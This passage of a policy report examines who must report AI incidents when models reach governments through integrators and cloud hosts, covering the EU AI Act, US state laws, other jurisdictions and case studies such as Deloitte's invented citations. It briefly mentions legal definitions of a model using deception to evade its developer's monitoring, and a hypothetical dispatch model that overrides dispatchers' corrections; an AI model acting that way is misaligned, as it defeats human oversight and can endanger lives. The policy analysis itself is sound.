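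There is an argument for the literal reading. Lawmakers postponed three sections of the Act by name but did not postpone the reporting chapter, and their explanation in the European Parliament and Council regulation mentions only those three sections. A cautious integrator could report anyway. Still, it would be odd for a regulator to punish a company for not reporting on a class of systems before the rules that define the class apply.

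The exemption for existing systems gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under the regulation's recitals, if an integrator lawfully sold one copy of a system before the cut-off, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. The recitals do not settle whether replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.2 in an otherwise identical assistant would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, a product first sold to one city in 2027 could be sold to another in 2029, and neither city would have to report the product's failures before August 2030.

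The guidance is also unsettled. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The 24-hour limits and the draft's account of what counts as a serious incident are therefore still proposals.

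### When a wrong answer becomes a serious incident

A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the deadline table. A near miss doesn't qualify, but the city must still report a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

In its draft, the European Commission proposes treating a malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes count, as in the Commission's example of a lender refusing someone a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable. A caseworker rejecting a student's claim on the assistant's advice would be similar. The test is harder to apply to a student who never claimed. The integrator would have to judge whether the student would have applied after a correct answer and whether the claim would have succeeded,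 since the wrong answer made no difference if the student's income was too high anyway.

The draft also excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected use of a system. If the city gave the public a tool that the integrator had built for trained caseworkers, the integrator might rely on this exclusion. The city could reply that the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and that the integrator should have expected this misuse.

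Most mistakes about benefits would probably not be severe enough to report. The Commission's draft would require reports of rights infringements only if they "significantly interfere" with rights protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The infringement must also concern an obligation under EU law, but the heating allowance is a German benefit under German rules. Losing the allowance may not count as serious harm to property either, because the draft mainly discusses damage, repair and replacement. A resident who went to hospital after weeks in an unheated flat would be a stronger case, because hospitalisation can count as serious harm to health. But the original error, in which part-time students give up a benefit they were entitled to, may never become reportable.

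If an intruder had altered the stored rules, other EU laws could matter more. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own rules for makers of digital products. Under Article 73, an integrator with an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law must report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations.

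### A worked timetable

To see how the deadlines work, suppose it is 2028 and the assistant is a new high-risk system. It tells students from other EU countries that they can't claim the allowance, although they can. EU law restricts discrimination between EU citizens by nationality, so this version is more likely to count as a rights infringement. About 2,000 students have received the wrong answer. Treating that as "large scale" is a guess, because the Commission hasn't given a number for the term.

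| Day | What happens | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first student gets the wrong answer and gives up | No deadline starts |
| 30 | An advice charity phones the city about three students | The charity has no reporting duty, and the city has yet to identify a serious incident |
| 37 | City staff search the logs and find the other cases | The city must suspend the assistant and, under the draft, inform the integrator and then the authority within 24 hours |
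| 38 | The city tells both | The integrator's 15 days begin, so it must report by day 53 at the latest |
| 39 | The integrator has had 24 hours to answer | If it hasn't, the city takes over the report, which is due by day 52 |
| 41 | The integrator confirms that the assistant probably caused the harm, and reports it | It could not lawfully have waited until day 53 |
| 48 | Seven days have passed since the report | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
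| 60 | The integrator's tests show that the model itself misreads the rule | No new deadline starts, and the developer may still know nothing |

The longest delay comes before anyone has a deadline. If the city's IT desk had closed the charity's complaint as a misunderstanding, the process might never have reached day 37. The charity could complain directly to the market surveillance authority if it suspected a breach of the Act, but it would have to know that it could.

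The wording of Article 73 leaves some doubt about the integrator's deadline. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Under the Commission's draft, they run from when the provider becomes aware, so the deadline is day 53. If they ran from when the city became aware, the deadline would be day 52. The difference would matter more if the city had waited 10 days before telling anyone.

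If the integrator had sold the same assistant in three member states and the error had affected all three, this could be a widespread infringement. The integrator would then have to report by day 40, one day before it confirmed the cause, but it could submit an incomplete report.

The city needs logs to find the other cases, and by day 37 a host that keeps conversations for 30 days will have deleted the first student's. From December 2027, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough in this example, but it wouldn't help a student who learned of the mistake a year later.

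If the same events happened in December 2026, almost none of these deadlines would start. The city has no duty under Article 26 to tell the integrator, and the integrator probably has no duty to tell the regulator. The developer of a systemic-risk model has a duty to report, but it is the company least likely to know about the students.

### Does anyone have to tell the developer?

The AI Act does not expressly require the integrator to inform the model's developer. Under Article 20, the closest provision, an integrator that believes its high-risk system breaks the rules must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its own authorised representative. The list in Osborne Clarke's text does not include the company that supplied the model.

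Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the integrator and its suppliers, including the developer. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act, so it mainly obliges the developer to help the integrator. The Act doesn't require a clause on reporting faults to the developer, though the two companies could add one and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences that can lead to fines.

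An integrator may contact the developer anyway, because it must investigate the incident and often can't explain a model's behaviour alone. But it can also add an instruction that corrects the answer and tell the authority that the problem is fixed, without contacting the developer.

The route through regulators is slower. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. In the timetable, the AI Office could answer a day 60 request as late as day 90. The developer would probably learn of the fault when the AI Office asked about it, two or three months after the first wrong answer.

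The AI Office may be able to notice sooner that failures in three countries involved the same model, if the reports named it. The Office is part of the Commission, which national authorities must immediately notify of every serious incident. However, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, the draft reporting form, has no field for the developer of an underlying model, although it asks for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version. An integrator could name the model in the free-text description, but a required field for the developer, model and version would be simple to add and much easier to search.

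The reporting channels that the Code of Practice requires should help an integrator that wants to tell the developer about an incident. If the integrator doesn't report it, the developer may never become aware of the incident, in which case its own time limit for reporting to the AI Office won't start.

### Telling the provider first, or everyone at once

Article 26(5) could instead require the deployer to notify the provider and the authority at the same time. The argument for notifying the provider first is that it can act on the information, for example by disabling a faulty feature or discovering that the city misunderstood a log. A regulator would have to begin by asking the provider what happened. The European Commission is also concerned, in its draft, about authorities receiving reports that require no action, and early messages from every deployer would add to them.

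But the provider also has a commercial reason to decide that an incident wasn't serious. If the city waits for the provider's opinion, the authority may hear the provider's account first, or never hear about the incident. A small city that depends on the integrator for support may be reluctant to contradict it.

Article 26(5) doesn't allow the city to wait for the provider's opinion. Under the draft's reading, the city must inform everyone within 24 hours, so notifying them all at once would usually save less than a day. It would mainly make reporting simpler, because an official could send one message to both addresses and would have no reason to think that telling the integrator was enough. Overall, this seems a small improvement. Adding the model's developer to the recipients would probably do more to get the fault repaired, but the city would first need to know who the developer was and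 remove residents' personal details.

### Military, security and testing exemptions

None of these reporting duties applies to an AI system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The type of organisation doesn't matter, so a private contractor can qualify for the exemption, while a defence ministry that uses an assistant for ordinary personnel questions may not. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, many shared systems should remain within the Act. For example, the exemption would not obviously cover an assistant that a ministry used for both intelligence analysis and housing claims.

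It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the developer, because it refers to AI systems while Article 55 concerns models, and a developer may sell the same model to hospitals and armies. The Act also doesn't affect member states' national security powers, so a government could refuse to release the information the developer would need for its report. The Act still applies to police forces, but their duty to report incidents doesn't cover sensitive operational data.

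Research and testing before a model or system goes on the market are also exempt, which is relevant to whether OpenAI was legally required to report the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a city could not use it to avoid the Act when piloting a new assistant with residents.

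## Reporting duties outside the European Union

Reporting duties are rarer and usually weaker outside the European Union, which is where most governments that import AI models are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such duties in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, defined as a company that has trained a model with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The twenty include Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The EU counts as one, and France and Germany also appear separately. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, are included because estimates put both companies' models below that threshold.

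Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only primary texts and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. If a completed search found no duty, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country without a rule from one nobody checked.

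The study covers what these documents require and can't show whether anyone files reports. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish the rules. The researchers relied on AI-assisted translation for the Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and German texts. They counted only duties triggered by serious harm, so they would have left out a rule that covers near misses alone.

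### Four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: the addressee who must receive the report, the trigger that makes it due, the period for sending it, and the consequence of failing to send it. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if any of the four is missing. That test is somewhat strict, since the Commission can fine a developer under Article 55 of the AI Act even though that duty has no fixed period. Still, a regulator can prove much more easily that a company missed a 72-hour deadline than that it wasn't "prompt".

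The researchers found 27 operative reporting provisions and 78 confirmed absences. The absences outnumber the jurisdictions because one country can have several AI documents that create no reporting duty. The researchers use "operative" loosely, counting recommendations and clauses in bills that no legislature has passed.

Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Six set a deadline in hours or days, and three of those also state a consequence. Two of the three are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all.

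Of the nine provisions that concern the provider, three are binding and in force, all from the EU. Elsewhere in the sample, no provider has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. A British template and Australian guidance call for companies to have reporting procedures but don't define what would trigger a report. If the city with the heating assistant were in Australia, it could ask the developer for its procedure, but it couldn't cite a law requiring the developer to follow it.

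### Who has to report instead

In several countries the duty falls on an organisation that the state already regulated for another reason, or on the state itself.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, intermediary rules | The appropriate authority | Material involving an offence that another law requires people to report | None | Loss of legal protection for hosting the material |
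| India, cybersecurity guidelines | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted exploitation | 6 hours | None stated |
| South Korea, financial guidelines | The financial supervisor | An AI incident that could become a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None |
| Japan, procurement guideline | Another part of the state | An AI incident in government use | No fixed period | None stated |
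| Brazil, resolution for the courts | Another part of the state | An adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |

India has five reporting provisions, as many as the EU, but none applies to a model's provider. The only binding one covers intermediaries, which are companies such as social networks that carry other people's content. The 2026 amendment to the rules for intermediaries shortened the deadlines for removing material but set no deadline for reporting it.

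Two other Indian documents deliberately separate reporting from punishment. The national AI guidelines propose an incident database that companies could report to without fear of a penalty, and a committee of the Reserve Bank of India recommends tolerance towards financial firms that disclose problems in good faith. This approach might produce more reports than fines would, especially of mistakes that a regulator would never otherwise discover, but it gives companies that prefer to stay silent no reason to report.

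South Korea comes closest to the EU in regulating developers. Its AI Framework Act of 2025 and the decree under it impose binding duties on companies whose models exceed a computing threshold and meet two other conditions, but neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. These guidelines go further than EU law in one respect, because companies should also report incidents that may be about to happen. When the study was written, a draft notification under the Framework Act, covering operators of the most powerful models, was out for consultation, and Schwab and colleagues thought it could close part of the gap.

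In Japan and Brazil, public bodies report to other public bodies. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires reports of adverse events in the judiciary. A broader AI bill would cover providers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. Japan's procurement guideline covers ministries and the companies that sell them generative AI. If the heating assistant belonged to a Japanese ministry, the integrator could therefore have to report a failure as a condition of doing business with the government. Schwab and colleagues classify the guideline as non-binding, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

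Reports within a government can help it identify which ministries have the same problem. But they may not reach the foreign company that can fix the model, and people outside the government can't use them to hold anyone to account.

### When a cyber or financial regulator gets the reports

Using an existing reporting channel has advantages. A bank already knows whom to call at its supervisor, and the supervisor can inspect the bank and order changes. Some financial rules also require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, which none of the AI-specific rules in the study require.

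Existing channels keep their original criteria for what must be reported. A cybersecurity team expects reports of intrusions and outages, while an anti-money-laundering authority expects reports of suspicious transactions. The heating assistant's wrong answer fits neither description. It could mislead every part-time student in a city without anyone breaking into a computer or losing personal data, so no report would be due. If an official sent one anyway, it would reach network security specialists, who might reasonably close it as out of scope.

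Regulators can change what triggers a report without building a new reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious, and it can later retrieve those reports as a group. A benefits regulator could similarly add "wrong advice from an automated system" to its complaint form.

Even then, each organisation would report only on its own service. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the sample responsible for combining reports across providers and deployments. If the same model misread benefit rules in Seoul, Nairobi and Brasília, three authorities might each record a minor local fault.

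### California and New York

The developer's home state can bind the developer directly, and some American states now do. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the final RAISE text from the New York State Legislature:

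1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

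A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

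| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the period starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
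| Who else may get them | The legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

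These definitions exclude almost everything likely to go wrong in a benefits office. Wrongly refusing an allowance to 100,000 people would not be a critical safety incident unless it met one of the four descriptions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the high threshold for harm and says it is unclear what would happen after a report.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 also did not cover OpenAI's hack in the summer of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it, called the narrower law a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked the state to expand the law's safeguards. In November, the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading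 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### Harm abroad that the developer never hears about

Neither state's law is limited to harm in the United States. SB 53's definitions have no territorial limit. The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the victims are. Both laws exclude risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government, but neither has a similar exclusion for foreign governments.

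Suppose a German city uses an American model to send out ambulances. The model keeps redirecting one after the dispatchers try to override it, and a patient dies. This could well count as loss of control causing death, although neither California's law nor New York's defines "loss of control". If it does, the developer would have to report it to California and, from January, also to New York.

But the developer would have to know about the death first. If the model runs in an isolated government installation, the developer can't see what happened, and neither law requires the cloud host, the integrator or the city to tell it. California's 15-day reporting period would never start. New York's 72-hour period wouldn't either, because the developer would have no facts on which to base a reasonable belief. Even where automated monitoring is possible, it doesn't replace reports from people. *Open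 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

New York's wording would matter if the city did complain. The 72 hours would start for a developer that had dispatch logs and a credible account of the death, even if it had not finished its own investigation. Under California's law, the developer might argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident.

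Both laws also put some indirect pressure on large developers to look for problems. These developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be penalized for not following it. A company whose framework promised to collect reports from foreign customers would have to do so, but nothing requires it to make that promise.

The laws also require a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it, along with the model's intended uses and supported languages. This could help a foreign city more, because the official in charge of the ambulances could contact the developer without going through the integrator, though the laws don't require the developer to reply.

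The city could also report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and SB 53 does not limit public reporting to Californians. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 doesn't require it to pass a public report on to the developer.

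The city would have a harder time learning about incidents elsewhere. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and even legislators may receive redacted copies, as CalMatters (2025) reported. California's list of possible recipients includes no foreign authority. New York's term "other governmental entities" is arguably broad enough to let its office send a report to Berlin, but the office wouldn't have to.

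The 24-hour rule is the most likely to produce a direct warning abroad. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If people in Germany were in immediate danger, that might be a German agency, though neither text mentions foreign agencies. For other incidents, the city would have to wait for California's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so the city may be unable to tell whether it concerns the model it uses.

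### China's rules and models used abroad

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, both of which Schwab and colleagues left out of their study. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem, for instance by further training the model, and report to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that offers its service only to customers abroad.

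China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025, apply to companies that operate networks in China or provide services through them. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident that is serious enough, and most other companies have four. These deadlines are much shorter than California's, but the rules cover damage to networks, information systems and the data and applications on them.

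A Chinese developer that served a foreign ministry from computers in China would therefore probably have to report a major break-in to the Chinese authorities. It probably would not have to report that its model had given bad advice to the foreign country's citizens. Many Chinese models reach foreign users as downloadable weights, and in that case the incident would happen on a network that no Chinese company operates.

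### What an importing state can demand

Schwab and colleagues set out to test the argument of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, that rules made in importing states can't realistically constrain frontier developers. In Leicht's view, even the EU has struggled. It has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing the Act against American companies is politically risky. The US government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic matter and won't accept foreign limits on it. Leicht concludes that importing states should concentrate on how organisations use AI within their borders.

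A related argument, based on cost, is that an AI developer could send detailed incident reports to Brussels and nothing to Nairobi. After the EU introduced strict data protection rules, many companies rebuilt their systems and used the same ones worldwide, but an AI developer can sell an identical model everywhere and change only the paperwork. This seems right about reports, which are easy to withhold, but it applies less to repairs. If a report to the AI Office led a developer to correct the shared model, customers in Kenya would also get the correction once they moved to the new version.

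The study partly supports Leicht. Outside the EU and South Korea, developers have almost no binding duties before they release a model. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If the British or Japanese institute found a dangerous flaw, it could only ask the developer to fix it.

But most of these governments already regulate deployers, platforms and banks and set conditions for what they buy, as Leicht recommends. Japan's guideline, for example, requires checks before a ministry starts using a generative AI system and again after a major model update. A government can set such conditions without authority over a company in California, because a supplier that refuses them doesn't get the contract. If the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a commercial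 reason to provide it. None of the instruments in the study favours domestic suppliers, a practice Leicht warns would be a step towards protectionism.

A government may be unable to make OpenAI report every incident in its country, but when a state body deploys an assistant, the government can refuse to buy it unless the integrator reports failures to the ministry, a national authority and the developer. It can also require its own officials to report failures in the same way, without a new AI law.

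A procurement contract binds the integrator, which may have little influence over the developer, and it doesn't cover private services that the government doesn't buy. A small country may also find that no supplier accepts its terms. Such a country could turn to the EU for help. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal, published by the ILINA Program, for countries to keep their own databases of serious incidents, sort the incidents by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share the databases with the AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This might help Kenya fix a flaw that it couldn't get fixed alone, although officials in Brussels would decide which cases to pursue.

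## Cases in which layered deployments went wrong

Outside the EU, few laws would force a supplier to report a failure, so much depends on who notices it and whom they choose to tell. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 show some of what happens. We know about most of them because an academic or a journalist noticed something, or because a company went to court. A mistake that a caseworker quietly corrected would not have made the news, so we can't infer from these cases how often AI services fail or how often outsiders notice first.

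### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

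Deloitte used AI for two purposes. The department agreed that Deloitte could analyse the framework's computer code with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The department licensed the tool and ran it in its own Azure tenancy, a customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. Accounting Times quotes Deloitte's later disclosure that the model was GPT-4o.

The invented references came from other tools. In a letter of 2 September 2025, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had used "MyAssist and ChatGPT" at the end of the review to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. MyAssist is Deloitte's own platform, which runs GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in a private cloud that Deloitte manages. For the citations, staff gave the AI their source list and draft footnotes to complete. This was risky because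 a language model can fill a gap with a plausible but invented title as easily as with a real one. Deloitte's reviewers caught some of the errors but not all.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found a problem they had missed. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge saw that the report credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book Rudge had never heard of. Rudge alerted the media, and later said the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

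Documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official emailed Deloitte on 1 July about broken links in 11 of the report's footnotes, under the heading of formatting issues. The broken links were weak evidence that the sources did not exist, since links to real sources often break and most of these had only a stray space in the address. Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July.

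Seven weeks later, on 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a list of works that did not seem to exist. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, phoned Deloitte at 1.24 p.m. and emailed 17 minutes later, asking for an answer by the end of the day (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). On 27 August the journalist wrote again. Deloitte had quoted a federal judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, and the case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

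The department then checked the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review. It could not find some of the sources. Other references were partly right, which made their errors harder to spot. One footnote had swapped the first names of two real authors, and another credited a real Senate report to the wrong committee.

Deloitte and the employment department disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte wrote in its letter to the finance department that it had told the employment department about "the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. The newspaper had already raised the suspicion of AI use, but the employment department appears to have received confirmation through Deloitte's letter to the finance department. Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct the statement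 and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

The finance department, which manages the government's consulting panel, had learned of the errors from the media and was considering whether they amounted to a "Significant Event" under the panel agreement. Here too, the company that made the errors was the first to assess how serious they were. Deloitte said they had no material adverse impact of the kind the agreement described.

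Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, 35 days after the journalist's first query, and the department published it on 3 October. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. By 8 October it had repaid the instalment, which was 22% of the contract price. In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

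Deloitte listed its changes to the report in a letter, and the only new disclosure about AI concerned the code-analysis tool in the department's tenancy. It listed none for MyAssist or ChatGPT, so a reader of the corrected report could easily conclude that the department's own system had invented the references.

The released correspondence contains no sign that anyone told Microsoft or OpenAI. Someone may have told them privately, but neither the department nor Deloitte treated notifying them as a step in fixing the problem. That was reasonable in one respect, because language models were already well known for inventing references, and Deloitte could correct the report without changing the model. A single complaint would have taught OpenAI little. But if many customers had reported the same kind of error, with the prompts and the model version, OpenAI could have learned how often requests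 to complete a citation go wrong and whether a newer model did better. In its letter, Deloitte didn't say which model had produced which error, or which version of ChatGPT its staff had used.

Microsoft was unlikely to notice on its own, since abuse monitoring does not look for false footnotes.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Deloitte's client wanted to know about the errors, but in the case of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, the customer was itself accused of misusing the service.

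On 6 August 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian article *'A million calls an hour'* that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. They worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call, which cover Israel and the Palestinian territories, and relied on leaked documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft was the cloud host, and the unit was the deploying body. The main complaint concerned storage and surveillance, so this is only partly an AI case.

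In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September, 50 days after publication, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI subscriptions and told the Israeli defence ministry why.

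Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data. Its reviewers used the company's own business records, such as accounts, contracts and internal messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers. The business records were enough to check an accusation once someone had made it, but Microsoft already had many of them in May, when it reached a conclusion more favorable to itself.

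The 50 days also gave the customer time to prepare. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Disabling a service stops further use of it but does not affect data the customer has already copied elsewhere.

Microsoft did not name the AI models the unit had used, so it is unclear whether they included another developer's model and, if so, whether that developer heard about the review before the public did.

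### Claude, Palantir and the US military

Anthropic's supply of Claude to the American military is a domestic case, but it shows how little a developer may learn when a government runs a model on classified networks. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments. Palantir, as the integrator, offered Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on a platform approved for secret information.

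On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nearly six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The public reports did not establish what Claude had done, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the operation. Nobody reported that the model had made a mistake, and the question was whether the use complied with Anthropic's policies.

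An unnamed official told the news site Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude played a part in the raid. But Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with its partners outside routine technical conversations, and declined to say whether the military had used Claude in the raid.

If an Anthropic employee did ask, Palantir, Anthropic's integrator, was the obvious company to approach, because it had the contract and staff with security clearances. But Palantir could not lawfully reveal classified details to someone without clearance, and it had a commercial reason not to annoy the Pentagon. A newspaper's sources gave the public information that Palantir might have been unable to give Anthropic.

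In a March 2026 court declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated that the company could not see what military users typed, alter the model during an operation or switch it off remotely. The government and its cloud provider had to approve any update.

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of disputes over the company's restrictions on military use, according to The American Bazaar. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

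This is compatible with Ramasamy's description, since a developer that can't alter the installed copy still decides how to train the next one. But the ruling is awkward for a foreign ministry, because repairs depend on the developer's ability to change a model, and a security-minded customer may regard that ability as a threat.

### Microsoft and the abuse of Azure OpenAI accounts

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were misusing customers' accounts on its Azure OpenAI service to produce content that broke its rules, including sexual images of celebrities. This time the cloud host noticed the problem itself, though no government service was involved.

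Microsoft sued the group in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and made the case public the next month in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. The company had revoked the group's access and strengthened its own safeguards, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft named four alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* in February 2025. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

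Microsoft had advantages here that it lacked with Unit 8200. The account holders were victims, so Microsoft could investigate the accounts without accusing a paying customer. The content clearly broke the rules, and the misuse left technical traces on systems Microsoft controlled. Microsoft could also cut off the group without asking OpenAI to retrain a model.

The lawsuit came about five months after the discovery, but the abuse may have stopped sooner, because a host can block an account long before it goes to court. Microsoft's announcements focused on its own actions and left unclear when OpenAI, whose image generator the group had used, learned of the abuse.

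### South Korea and the June 2026 export restrictions

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models cut off the South Korean government's access, which it had just gained. On 3 June, The Korea Times (2026) reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the state body that responds to cyber incidents, had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos models with cyber defenders.

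SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, lost access before everyone else. It was among roughly 150 organisations that joined in early June, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026). American officials were worried about the company's alleged ties to China, and the White House told Anthropic to cut off its access, which Anthropic did immediately. *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, adds that the company denied having such ties. Its parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in a Chinese state carrier until 2009.

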